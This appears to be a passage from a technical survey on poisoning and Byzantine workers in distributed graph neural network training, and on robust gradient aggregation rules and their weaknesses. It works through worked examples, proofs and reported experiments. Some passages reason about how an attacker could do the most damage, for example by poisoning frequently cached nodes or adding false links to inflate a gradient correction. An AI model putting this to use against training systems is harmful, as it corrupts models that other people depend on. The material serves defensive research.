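Caching reduces traffic but keeps false values in use for longer. In RapidGNN, the system of Niam and colleagues, each worker stores the features of the remote nodes it uses most often. It prepares the next epoch's cache during the current epoch and swaps it in at the end. A false feature in the cache can therefore remain in use after its source is corrected, possibly into the following epoch. An attacker would do best to alter the most frequently used nodes, since workers cache these.

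Some systems reuse old embeddings, the hidden-layer values of remote nodes, instead of fetching new ones. *SNI-GNN* (2026) found in tests on four machines that the gap between stored and current embeddings widens when workers synchronise less often. *VISAGNN* (2025) proves that the error in the final embeddings is bounded by a sum of such gaps over the layers.

That theorem covers only ageing. Similar reasoning may well apply to a false embedding, but it would offer little protection, because an attacker can make the gap between the false embedding and the correct one as large as they like. Ageing also makes an attack somewhat harder to detect. An operator who compared stored embeddings with fresh ones would have to tolerate the normal gap, which is larger in systems that synchronise rarely.

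### Grappa's isolated partitions and rotating chunks

In Grappa, workers exchange no features or activations within an iteration. Each worker trains on the data it already has and shares only gradients. In tests with 16 GPUs on eight machines, Grappa's epochs were on average 4 times as fast as DGL's, and up to 13 times as fast.

This isolation is temporary, so it does not fully close the second route. A worker confined to one partition would miss many of its nodes' neighbours, so Grappa periodically changes the partitions. It first divides the graph into chunks. Each worker keeps one chunk throughout and pairs it with a different chunk in each *super-epoch*, a group of several epochs. With four chunks, worker 0 trains on chunks 0 and 1, then on 0 and 2, then on 0 and 3.

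Suppose chunk 3 is poisoned. Worker 3 always holds it. If the other workers rotate in the same order, worker 2 trains on it in the first super-epoch, worker 1 in the second and worker 0 in the third. Two of the four workers hold it at any time, which breaks the usual requirement that fewer than half of the workers be bad. After three super-epochs, every worker has trained on it. Since workers train on the combined partition, false labels would probably travel with the chunk, which they can't do in DistDGL.

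In a larger cluster, each honest worker trains on the poisoned chunk for fewer epochs. With 16 chunks and 500 epochs, an even schedule would give each one about 33. Later training on clean data might undo some of the damage, so a worker that received the chunk near the end of training could do the most lasting harm.

All this is inferred from the published schedule. Xu and colleagues didn't test poisoned data, and nobody else seems to have tested a poisoned chunk in such a system.

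False features may reach workers even before they receive the chunk. At the start of each super-epoch, Grappa copies the features of halo nodes to the workers that need them. With four random partitions of ogbn-papers100M, each partition took up about 57 GB, compared with 79 GB for the whole dataset, so every worker held a large part of the graph. The paper isn't entirely clear on how much the halo nodes contribute, because it also describes a correction for neighbours missing from the local partition.

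That correction could create another weakness. It multiplies each batch's gradient by

$$c = \frac{1}{\sum_v \left(\frac{d_v^{\text{global}}}{d_v^{\text{local}}} - 1\right) s_v}$$

where the sum runs over the target nodes, the two degrees count a node's links in the whole graph and in the local partition, and $s_v$ is the number of sampled neighbours. Take a batch in which every target has 20 links, 10 of them local. If an attacker adds nine false local links to each target and the system keeps the old global count, the factor becomes 19 times as large. If the two counts were equal, the formula would divide by zero, so the software presumably contains some safeguard that the paper doesn't mention.

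An operator could stop the rotation and keep the partitions fixed. In three-layer models on Reddit, doing so lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 84.6% for a GCN, from 92.5% to 90.7% for GAT, and from 95.9% to 95.6% for GraphSAGE. The loss is small for GraphSAGE, but fixing the partitions would not remove the halo copies.

Xu and colleagues also report that the GCN's accuracy fell to 65.9% when workers sampled half of their nodes from other partitions, which would make isolation attractive even without an attacker. However, the results for this variant may not come from separate runs, because the accuracies for all three models match, to four decimal places, results the paper lists elsewhere for DGL.

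### Random node pairs in link prediction

Isolation lowers accuracy more when the task is to predict missing links. The model then learns from both real edges and negative samples, which are pairs of nodes with no edge between them. Huang and Lee (2025), in *Demystifying Distributed Training of Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction*, found that accuracy dropped when workers could draw negative samples only from their own partitions. Giving every worker access to the full graph restored accuracy to the level of centralised training, but could require transferring thousands of gigabytes of data per epoch.

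This creates a route for false features that doesn't depend on cut edges. If the graph has four equal partitions and a worker picks the second node of a negative pair uniformly from the whole graph, about a quarter of those nodes lie in the poisoned partition, however well METIS has separated it from the others. Huang and Lee's system, SpLPG, reduces the traffic by up to about 80% by removing less important edges from the copies that workers use for negative samples. Workers can still access nodes in other partitions, so SpLPG would reduce the spread of false features but not stop it.

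### Changes spreading through hidden links

*Poisoning-based Link Inference Attacks Against Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on poison crossing between participants, although its purpose was to discover private links. In its example, a compromised hospital tries to find out whether one of its patients is connected to a patient elsewhere. The attacker records the shared model's predictions for other participants' nodes, disturbs the training on one of its own nodes, and then checks the predictions again, treating a large change as evidence of a link.

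The experiment used five participants, one of them malicious, with an overlap rate of 0.3 between the participants' nodes. Training ran for 500 epochs, with the attack active from epoch 250 to 290. One version of the attack flips a node's label, and the other pushes the model to increase its error on that node. Both versions also alter the update the attacker sends, so the attacker is Byzantine rather than just a worker with poisoned data.

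On the citation graph Cora, with a GCN and ordinary averaging, the stronger version of the attack found 99% of the real links, and 95% of the links it reported were real. The signal weakened with distance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.98 at telling direct neighbours from unlinked nodes, 0.96 for nodes two edges away, and 0.83 for nodes three edges away. Under FLTrust, a robust aggregator, the share of reported links that were real fell to 76%.

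The attack also damaged the shared model. Training accuracy dropped from about 95% to 71% during the attack and recovered only to 83–85% afterward. Yang and colleagues take the incomplete recovery as a sign that the disturbance had spread through message passing and was hard to remove.

However, the participants exchange model weights, not features or activations, so the attacker's false data never enters another participant's message passing directly. A simpler explanation is that linked nodes tend to be alike, and a model that learns to misclassify one paper will probably change its predictions for similar papers too. Comparing linked pairs with equally similar unlinked pairs would help to separate the two explanations, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Their results show that one participant can disturb predictions for other participants' nodes, but are weak evidence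 for the feature route in DistDGL.

Two attacks on embeddings are also only distantly related, because no honest participant uses the false values as neighbour embeddings in its own training. *Graph-Fraudster* (2021) perturbs node embeddings in vertical federated learning to mislead a model on the server. *Personalized Subgraph Federated Learning with Sheaf Collaboration* (2025) tests clients that send arbitrary embeddings to a server.

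### The untested effect on accuracy

Nobody appears to have measured how much accuracy a model loses when honest workers train on false features. In Zhang and colleagues' description of Disttack, the other workers sample and train on clean data, so the reported drops in accuracy should come only from the poisoned worker's gradients. An attack on a system like DistDGL could do more damage if the false features were in the shared store.

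Disttack isn't well suited to exploiting both routes, because its edge score favours removing cut edges, and honest workers would receive the false features through those edges. An attacker who wanted to use the cut edges would keep them and concentrate on altering the nodes at the boundary.

To measure the two routes separately, an experimenter could train the same model three times with the same poisoned partition. In the first run, the honest workers would receive clean copies of the partition's features, but the poisoned worker's gradient would still enter the average. In the second, they would receive the false features, but the average would exclude the poisoned worker's gradient. The third would include both the false features and the gradient. Repeating the runs with METIS and random partitions would show whether cutting fewer edges reduces the damage or only concentrates it on fewer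 target nodes.

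## Aggregation rules that limit one worker's influence

A robust aggregator replaces the plain mean with a rule whose output stays near the honest workers' mean when a few gradients are bad. It can't repair gradients that honest workers computed from false features.

### Five rules on four numbers

Suppose four workers train a model with a single weight and send the gradients 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and −9, the last of which is poisoned. The three honest gradients average 1.0, but all four average −1.5, so plain averaging moves the weight in the wrong direction. Each of the following rules takes one gradient per worker and returns one gradient for the update.

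For each weight, the coordinate-wise median sorts the workers' values and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if the number of workers is even. Here, that gives 0.9.

The trimmed mean also treats each weight separately. It drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. With $f=1$ it drops −9 and 1.2, and the result is again 0.9. The trimmed mean and the median always agree when there are four workers and $f=1$, but with 16 workers the trimmed mean averages 14 values and the median averages only the middle two.

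Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole gradients. It scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and outputs the gradient with the lowest score. In the example, $n-f-2$ is 1, so only the nearest neighbour counts. The three honest values are each 0.2 from their nearest neighbour, so they tie at 0.04, while −9 scores 96.04. Krum therefore outputs an honest gradient, but it could be 0.8 or 1.2 rather than 1.0.

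Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, introduced centred clipping. It starts from a guess $v$, normally the previous step's output, and lets each worker's gradient $x_i$ pull the guess by a limited amount:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(x_i - v)$$

The factor $s_i$ is 1 if the distance from $x_i$ to $v$ is at most a chosen radius $\tau$. Otherwise it is $\tau$ divided by that distance, which shortens the difference $x_i - v$ to length $\tau$.

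If $v = 1$ and the radius $\tau$ is 1, the honest workers contribute 0, 0.2 and −0.2. The bad worker's contribution would be −10, but the rule shortens it to −1, and the output is 0.75. With a radius of 0.3, the output is 0.925. The rule can repeat the calculation from the new guess, but Karimireddy and colleagues found that one pass is often enough.

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) introduces SMEA, short for smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging. SMEA examines every group of $n-f$ gradients, measures how much each group varies in the direction where it varies most, and averages the group that varies least by this measure. Here that group is the three honest values, so the output is exactly 1.0.

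The rules differ in how many bad workers their guarantees cover and how much computation they require. In this table, $d$ is the number of weights.

| Rule | Output in the example | Bad workers covered | Smallest cluster for one bad worker | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9 | $f < n/2$ | 3 | about $nd$ |
| Trimmed mean | 0.9 | $f < n/2$ | 3 | about $nd \log n$ |
| Krum | 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 | $2f + 2 < n$ | 5 | about $n^2 d$ |
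| Centred clipping | 0.75 with $\tau = 1$ | up to 10% | 10 | about $nd$ per pass |
| SMEA | 1.0 | $f < n/2$ | 3 | one calculation for every group of $n-f$ |

The proof for centred clipping allows at most 10% of workers to be bad, but the rule also performed well in tests with a larger share. When 5 or 11 of the 25 workers training an image classifier were bad, it had the best accuracy in almost every case. The proven bound on its error is very loose, with a factor of 4,000 that Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to reduce.

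*Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) describes theoretically optimal rules such as SMEA as requiring too much computation to be practical. With 20 bad workers out of 100, SMEA would have to compare about $5 \times 10^{20}$ groups of workers. With one bad worker among $n$, it compares only $n$ groups, each leaving out a different worker. The usual objection therefore hardly applies to a cluster of 16 with one poisoned worker, where SMEA would compare 16 groups.

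### (f, κ)-robustness

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a common measure for such rules. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any gradients $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\left\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\right\|^2 \le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\right\|^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the group. In words, the squared distance between the output and the honest mean is at most $\kappa$ times the honest gradients' average squared distance from that mean. A smaller $\kappa$ is better. The inequality has to hold for every group because the rule has no way of knowing which workers are honest.

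In the example, the median's squared error is 0.01 and the honest values' average squared distance from their mean is 0.027, a ratio of 0.375. If −9 were instead an honest outlier and 1.2 the bad value, the honest mean would be −2.4 and the ratio would rise to 0.50. Allouah and colleagues show that no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.5 for one bad worker out of four. The plain mean has no finite $\kappa$ because one bad value can move it any distance.

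For the trimmed mean, they give

$$\kappa \approx \frac{f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

up to a constant factor. With one bad worker out of 16, this is 0.08, close to the lower limit of 0.07. The corresponding values are 1.07 for Krum and 1.15 for the median. As the cluster grows, the trimmed mean's value falls towards zero but the other two only fall towards 1. Krum's problem is easy to see, because its output is one worker's gradient and is as noisy as that worker's data, however many others there are.

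Allouah and colleagues fix this with *nearest neighbour mixing*, which replaces every gradient with the average of its $n-f$ nearest gradients, including itself, before aggregation. The honest values 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 all become 1.0, and −9 becomes −2.4, so the median is 1.0. With this step added, the median and Krum both reach a $\kappa$ of order $f/n$, the best possible order, but the step requires comparing all pairs of gradients.

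If workers compute full gradients on their own data, $\kappa$ also gives a guarantee for training. After $T$ steps, the squared gradient norm of the honest loss is at most $4\kappa\zeta^2$ plus a term proportional to $1/T$, where $\zeta^2$ is the heterogeneity that also determines the error floor. The result allows non-convex losses, so it suits GNNs better than bounds that require the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. But it only guarantees a nearly flat point, which could still have a high error.

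SMEA satisfies a stricter version of the definition, whose right-hand side uses the honest gradients' variance only in the direction where they vary most, rather than the sum over all directions. A small cluster limits the difference between the two versions. For example, 15 honest gradients can differ from their mean in at most 14 independent directions, so the total variance is at most 14 times the largest variance in any one direction.

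All five rules need an honest majority, which Grappa's rotation of partitions can destroy even when only one chunk of the graph is poisoned. Bant, Molodtsov and colleagues' defence, does not need one. The server keeps a small trusted dataset and tests each worker's gradient on it. It weights each worker in proportion to how much the gradient lowers the error on that data, smooths the weights over time, and leaves out any gradient that raises the error. In theory, one reliably honest worker is enough. The method requires an extra evaluation per worker in every step, and for a GNN the trusted nodes would also need trusted neighbours.

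### Noise and repeated small errors

Robust rules can do harm when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of an odd number of workers whose gradients are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The expected gradient is 0, but the median and Krum always output +1 or −1, no matter how many workers there are.

They also trained a digit classifier on 16 honest workers, all with the same mix of data, in which each class was half as common as the one before. Each worker used one image per step. With the median and Krum, accuracy stalled at about 75%, the share of the two most common classes, because these rules kept discarding gradients from rare classes as outliers. With centred clipping and the trimmed mean, it did not stall there. A DistDGL batch of 1,000 target nodes averages out much of the noise found in single-example batches, but it would not remove lasting differences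 between partitions.

A bad worker can also send values within the normal spread of honest ones. In the four-worker example, sending 0.7 gives a median of 0.9, the same as sending −9, but 0.7 looks ordinary. An attacker who repeats such a small shift at every step can move the model far. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method that ignores which worker sent what in earlier steps can be left with a permanent error of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\delta$ is the share of bad workers. Their proof requires at least four bad workers, and more for longer runs, so it doesn't show what a single one can do.

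Their remedy is worker momentum. Instead of its latest gradient $g_i$, each worker sends a running average

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\,m_i$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this averages roughly the last ten gradients. The variance of the noise in honest workers' gradients falls to about a tenth, while a constant push in one direction keeps its full size and becomes easier to separate from the noise. In their tests, momentum generally improved all the rules. The averaging has to happen before aggregation, so Adam's own momentum doesn't serve this purpose in ordinary distributed training, where each worker applies Adam to gradients that are already combined.

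### Clipping before or after averaging

Many training scripts already use gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold but keeps its direction. Whether clipping helps against a bad worker depends on when the script applies it.

Suppose three workers send the gradient 1 and the fourth sends −30. The mean is −6.75, and clipping it to length 1 gives −1, so the model takes a full-sized step in the wrong direction. Clipping each worker's gradient before averaging instead gives 1, 1, 1 and −1. Their mean is 0.5, so the model takes a half-sized step in the right direction. In general, if there are $n$ workers, clipping every gradient to length $c$ before averaging means one worker can shift the mean by at most $2c/n$.

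PyTorch does not clip gradients by default. Users who want clipping normally call `clip_grad_norm_` between the backward pass and the update. In distributed training, PyTorch averages the workers' gradients during the backward pass, so this call clips the mean. This limits the size of the step but does not change its direction.

An operator can reverse the order by attaching a communication hook, a function that PyTorch runs on each bundle of gradients in place of the normal all-reduce. The hook would clip the worker's gradient before sending it. A GCN with 82,000 weights normally fits into one bundle, so the hook could measure the length of the whole gradient. This adds no network traffic, and nobody has to see anyone else's gradient. It works against a poisoned worker because that worker runs the program as written, but a Byzantine worker could skip the clipping.

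The clipping threshold would have to fall as training proceeds. If three honest gradients have shrunk to 0.1 and the threshold is still 1, a poisoned gradient clipped to −1 makes the mean −0.175 and reverses the update. Early clipping might work well against Disttack, whose poisoned gradients were abnormally large. It would probably help less against Metattack and SGA, which barely changed the gradients' length on Arxiv but still reduced accuracy substantially.

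### Why all-reduce gets in the way

The median, Krum and the other rules need each worker's gradient, but an all-reduce normally returns only the sum. The median can't be computed from the sum, because gradients of 1, 1 and 1 have the same sum as 0, 0 and 3 but a different median.

In the common ring version, each worker divides its gradient into $n$ slices and passes running totals to the next worker, which obscures the individual values. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three clients whose values for one weight are −10, 7 and 8. Client 3 sends 8 to client 1, which adds −10 and sends −2 to client 2. Client 2 then adds 7 to get the total of 5. If an attacker changes −10 to −200, client 2 receives −192 and can't tell which of the other two clients is responsible.

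In the butterfly version, each worker collects one slice of the gradient from all the other workers and averages it. Because it has all $n$ values for each weight in that slice, it could take their median or trimmed mean instead, with no extra traffic. Krum and SMEA need distances between whole gradients, but squared distances add up across slices, so each worker could compute its slice's contribution and the workers would only have to exchange about $n^2$ extra numbers.

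For a GNN, it may be simplest to send every gradient to every worker. The gradient of a GCN with 82,000 weights takes up about 0.33 MB, so each of 16 workers would receive 4.9 MB per step, much less than the 34 MiB of node features that Niam and colleagues measured for a single batch. With a billion-parameter language model, each worker would receive 60 GB per step. Replacing all-reduce in GNN training is therefore mostly a matter of changing the software, whereas bandwidth is the main obstacle for large language models.

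### Byzantine-tolerant all-reduce

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes a protocol for volunteers who train a large model together without a trusted server. The protocol combines a butterfly all-reduce with centred clipping and random checks.

In each step, a public random seed determines which examples each worker must use. Each worker computes its gradient, splits it into slices and broadcasts a hash (a short fingerprint) of each slice, which commits the worker to those values. It then sends each slice to the worker in charge of that part of the gradient. That worker combines the slices it receives by centred clipping, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.

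The worker in charge of a slice could cheat, so the others test its result. When centred clipping has converged to $\hat{x}$, the workers' differences from it cancel out once the factors $s_i$ have shortened them:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(x_i-\hat{x})=0$$

Checking this directly would require all the gradients, so the workers instead jointly draw a random direction after everyone has published their hashes. Each worker broadcasts a single number, the component of its clipped difference along that direction, and the numbers must add up to zero.

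The protocol also picks random validators. Each validator spends the step recomputing another worker's gradient from the public seed and comparing its hash with the published one. If the hashes differ, the validator accuses that worker, and all the workers repeat the calculation. They ban the accused worker if the accusation is right and the validator if it is wrong.

Each worker transfers on the order of $d+n^2$ data, compared with $d$ for an efficient all-reduce. The $n^2$ term is negligible for large models. For a GCN with 82,000 weights, it would equal $d$ at about 286 workers if both terms had the same constant factor.

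Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, 7 of them Byzantine. With strong clipping, one validator per step was enough to counter every attack except one that stays within the normal variation, which required two validators. The workers usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps, and accuracy recovered. Without an attack, strong clipping lowered final accuracy by 0.6%. In a language-model run with 64 machines, 31 of them Byzantine, banning the attackers took 100 to 150 steps.

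Two validators out of 16 use an eighth of the computing power. Centred clipping added less than 3% to the time per step in normal operation and less than 4% during an attack, even on an ordinary processor. These percentages are for a language model whose steps took 28.56 seconds. GNN steps are usually far shorter, so the same fixed delays would take up a larger share of each step.

The protocol assumes that every worker can access all the training data. In DistDGL, each machine stores its own partition, so a validator would have to fetch a poisoned worker's features from the poisoned machine. The validator would then compute the same gradient from the same false data, and the hashes would match. Random checks catch a Byzantine worker that submits a made-up gradient, but only clipping would protect against a worker that computes its gradient correctly from poisoned data.

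### Later designs

Fang and colleagues adapted the ring instead. In their method, BRACE, each client sends only the sign of every gradient component, +1 or −1, and the ring adds up the signs. The update for a weight is +1 if its total is above a threshold $\lambda$, and −1 otherwise. A gradient of −30 counts no more than one of −0.3. BRACE doesn't need anyone to see individual gradients, and with 32-bit numbers it sends about 52% as much data as an ordinary ring.

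BRACE assumes that clients may corrupt their data or gradients but pass on the totals correctly, which fits a poisoned worker. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 malicious clients out of 100, the error rate with BRACE was 24% to 26% under attack, compared with 24% without an attack. With a plain ring, it rose as high as 89%. On an easier image dataset, BRACE withstood 40% malicious clients but failed at 45%.

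The threshold must suit the size of the cluster. Fang and colleagues used $\lambda=5$ with 100 clients. With four workers the total can never exceed 4, so this threshold would give −1 for every weight in every step. Even with a suitable threshold, the update no longer shows how large each component was.

Their results also show that the older rules can do worse than the plain ring. When malicious clients only flipped labels on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the plain ring's error rate stayed at 19%, compared with 24% for Krum, 25% for the median and 29% for the trimmed mean. Peng and colleagues likewise found that the plain mean can beat robust aggregators when attackers change only labels and workers' data differ greatly.

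Another option is to let only trusted machines do the averaging. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training language models over the internet, in which contributors send their model weights to machines run by the operator, Pluralis. The stated reason is reliability, since a contributor who dropped out partway through averaging would spoil part of the result. The operator also receives each contribution separately, so it could replace the average with a robust rule without changing how the machines communicate.

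### Stability under poisoning and Byzantine failure

When an aggregation rule selects some gradients and discards others, a small change in honest data can sharply change its output. Boudou and colleagues used one such rule, SMEA, to compare the instability caused by poisoned workers with that caused by Byzantine workers.

In a case like the one in their proof, three workers, one of them poisoned, send 0, −1 and 0.9. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.9, and outputs 0.45. If the first worker is honest and has five examples, changing one of them could move that worker's gradient to −0.2. The closest pair would then be −0.2 and −1, and the output would be −0.6, so a change to one example would reverse the direction of the update. The plain mean would only move from −0.03 to −0.10.

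Boudou and colleagues proved that, for SMEA with convex losses, poisoning adds instability of order exactly $f/(n-f)$. The upper bound holds for any rule that averages $n-f$ of the gradients, however it selects them. The larger bound for Byzantine workers comes from a general result that robust rules limit the added instability to order $\sqrt{\kappa}$, with $\kappa$ from the stricter definition.

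The proof that Byzantine workers can do more damage requires $f \ge n/3$, because there must be enough attackers to make SMEA discard a whole group of honest workers. With one bad worker and an honest majority, only a cluster of three meets this condition, so the extra damage remains unproven for one bad worker in a cluster of ten.

The more favourable bound for poisoning assumes that the dataset is fixed before training, so it does not cover Disttack as described in its pseudocode, where the attacker changes the data again in every iteration.

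## Why differences between graph partitions weaken robust aggregation

A robust aggregator can stay close to the honest workers' mean only if honest workers send similar gradients. In distributed GNN training, this similarity depends largely on how the operator divides the graph. The usual tool, METIS, tends to give workers quite different data.

### How cutting few edges separates the classes

In a homophilic graph, splitting a class between two workers cuts many edges, so METIS tends to keep each class together. Zhu and colleagues proved this for a simple case with two classes of equal size and two partitions of equal size. The chance of an edge is proportional to $h$ for two nodes of the same class and to $1-h$ for two nodes of different classes, with $h \ge 0.5$. If $\beta$ is the first class's share of the first partition, the expected number of cut edges is proportional to

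$$1-2\beta(1-\beta)-(2\beta-1)^2h$$

Consider a graph with two equally large classes, split evenly between two workers, in which a fraction $h=0.8$ of edges join nodes of the same class. The expected fraction of edges cut is 0.5 if each worker holds an even mix of classes, 0.425 if the mix is 75% and 25%, and 0.2 if the classes are completely separated. The division with the fewest cut edges therefore puts each class on its own worker. Real graphs have more classes and a messier structure, so METIS will rarely separate the classes completely.

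If workers ignore edges cut by the partitioning, as they do in Zhu and colleagues' system, nodes lose some of their neighbours. Suppose there are two classes and 90% of a partition's nodes belong to the first. A node of the second class in that partition has, on average, 69% of its remaining neighbours in the first class, compared with 20% in the whole graph. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for a one-layer GNN whose weights start at zero, the workers' expected first gradients for such a node differ more as the partitions' class mixes diverge.

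DistDGL keeps cut edges, so that proof doesn't apply to it directly. But each DistDGL worker draws target nodes from its own partition, so the workers still train on different mixes of labels. In the same one-layer model, with features that encode each node's class, $h=0.8$, and two partitions with opposite 90/10 label mixes, the first gradients are (0.0875, 0.0125) on one worker and (−0.0125, −0.0875) on the other, even with every edge in place. The angle between them is 106 degrees. With evenly mixed partitions, both workers would send (0.0375, −0.0375). Plain averaging of the two unequal gradients gives the same result, but a rule that favours one worker's gradient over the other's does not.

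Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect on a citation graph with 1.3 billion edges and three workers. With METIS partitions, each worker's training loss settled at a different level. When they assigned nodes to workers at random, the three loss curves were indistinguishable. This is only indirect evidence about node classification in DistDGL, because they recorded losses rather than gradients, trained on link prediction, and ignored edges between partitions.

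### A rare class on one worker

Suppose four workers train a model with a single weight, and only one honest worker holds nodes of a rare class. That worker sends 4, because the model still gets the class wrong. The other two honest workers have nothing to correct and send 0. The poisoned worker also sends 0.

The mean of the honest gradients is 1.33. The plain mean of all four gradients is 1, so training continues at three quarters of its proper speed. The median, trimmed mean, Krum and SMEA all give 0, so the model learns nothing about the rare class.

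Choosing a better robust rule would not help. Under Allouah and colleagues' definition of robustness, the output must be close to the mean of any three of the four gradients, relative to how much those three vary. Three of them are 0 and so don't vary, which means every rule that meets the definition has to output 0. The server would receive the same four numbers if the worker sending 4 were the poisoned one, and then 0 would be correct.

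The plain mean does better here only because the poisoned gradient is small. If the poisoned worker sends a negative number, the median stays at 0 and the mean falls. The mean remains closer than the median to 1.33 until the poisoned gradient reaches −4, equal in size and opposite in sign to the rare-class worker's gradient. Below −4, the median is closer.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) reports the same failure in real training with no attacker. They trained a digit classifier on 20 workers, using data in which some classes were much rarer than others. When every worker had the same mix of classes, all the rules reached at least 97.7% accuracy. When they split the data by class, plain averaging and centred clipping both reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%. These two rules learned only the two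 or three most common classes.

An attacker can make this worse without sending anything unusual. In the mimic attack, also from Karimireddy and colleagues, malicious workers copy the output of one honest worker, which gives that worker's data too much weight. With 5 malicious workers out of 25 and data split by class, accuracy was 92.7% with the plain mean, 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum. A poisoned worker could probably do something similar by filling its partition with copies of common, correctly labelled nodes, so that its gradient looks like those of the majority.

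If the model can fit every honest worker's data at once, the honest gradients and the differences between them shrink towards zero as training proceeds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the optimum despite the attack, provided these differences are small enough relative to the overall gradient. This result suits very large networks, but a GCN with 82,000 weights probably can't fit every label in a graph the size of Reddit.

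### Label flipping and the case for the plain mean

Peng and colleagues turned this weakness into an argument for ordinary averaging. Their claim covers poisoned labels only, where the bad gradient stays within a distance $A$ of the honest mean. Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between any honest worker's gradient and the honest mean, and $\delta$ the share of workers that are poisoned. If $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size, the squared gradient that remains after long training is of the following order:

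| Aggregator | Remaining error | With one poisoned worker in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | $0.010\,\xi^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | $0.016\,\xi^2$ |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | $0.020\,\xi^2$ |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | $0.100\,\xi^2$ |
| Best possible | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | $0.010\,\xi^2$ |

FABA repeatedly removes the gradient farthest from the average of the remaining gradients. With one poisoned worker in four, its figure rises to $1.0\,\xi^2$ and the trimmed mean's to $0.25\,\xi^2$, compared with $0.06\,\xi^2$ for the plain mean.

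The table compares upper bounds, so a rule with a worse bound may still do better in practice. It also leaves out constants and, for the trimmed mean, a factor that can grow with the number of honest workers. The result that the plain mean matches the best possible order at any share of poisoned workers is firmer.

Peng and colleagues then trained image classifiers on ten workers, one of which had false labels. They used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and divided the data evenly, somewhat unevenly, or with one class per worker. In one version of the attack, the poisoned worker changed each label $b$ to $9-b$. In the other, it gave each image the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability.

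With one class per worker, the plain mean was the most accurate rule in every test, and the trimmed mean failed with neural networks on both datasets. When the data was evenly divided, the plain mean was visibly the worst rule for softmax regression on the digits, while the neural networks mostly came close to their normal accuracy regardless of the rule.

With one class per worker, even the plain mean fell short of its normal accuracy, and no aggregator could have fully restored it. Only the poisoned worker had examples of its class, which makes up about a tenth of the test images, so a system that excluded that worker perfectly would reach only about 90% accuracy. A METIS partition that holds nearly all the nodes of some class would create the same problem.

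A further test varied both how unevenly the classes were spread and how many of the poisoned worker's labels were false. The rules included LFighter, a defence against label flipping that groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group. These are some of the accuracies (%) for a small neural network on the digits:

| Spread of classes | False labels | Plain mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
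|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| Uneven | None | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Uneven | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| Very uneven | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| Very uneven | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

On very uneven data, the trimmed mean scored more than 14 points below the plain mean before any labels were changed. The attack lowered its score by another 7.5 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the defence, which kept discarding honest workers' contributions.

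The third row is the main exception to the claim in the paper's title, *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators*. With uneven data and every label false, the plain mean lost about 11 points while FABA and LFighter lost nothing. Peng and colleagues recommend the plain mean when the data are uneven enough, or when the attack shifts the gradient about as much as honest workers' gradients differ from each other. The results support that advice at the extremes, but to follow it an operator would have to know roughly how uneven the partitions are and how many labels are false.

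### Label, edge and feature changes on a graph

For false labels, the argument also applies to at least one GNN, SGC, which is the linear model in Disttack's tests. SGC combines each node's features with those of its neighbours in a fixed way, then trains softmax regression on the result, so Peng and colleagues' bound on $A$ holds as long as the combined features are non-negative. For GNNs with several trainable layers, the closest evidence is Peng and colleagues' finding that $A$ stayed bounded in small image networks.

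Whether $A$ is also similar to $\xi$ depends on the partitions. The proofs imply that $A$ is at most about eight times $\xi$ in softmax regression with ten classes, nine honest workers and one class per worker, if the workers' features are of similar size. $A$ and $\xi$ were close in the experiments. Partitions with more similar class mixes would have a smaller $\xi$, which would weaken the case for the mean. None of these papers reports $\xi$ for METIS partitions of a real graph.

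Edge changes can break the bound in some models but not in others. If a model averages neighbours' values, the result can't exceed the largest input, whatever the edges are. But a GCN's weights don't add up to 1. Suppose a node has 99 neighbours that have no other links, and all features are 1. Each neighbour has a weight of $1/\sqrt{100 \times 2} \approx 0.07$, so the node's combined value is about 7. An attacker who rewires edges to create such hubs can increase the gradient without changing any features.

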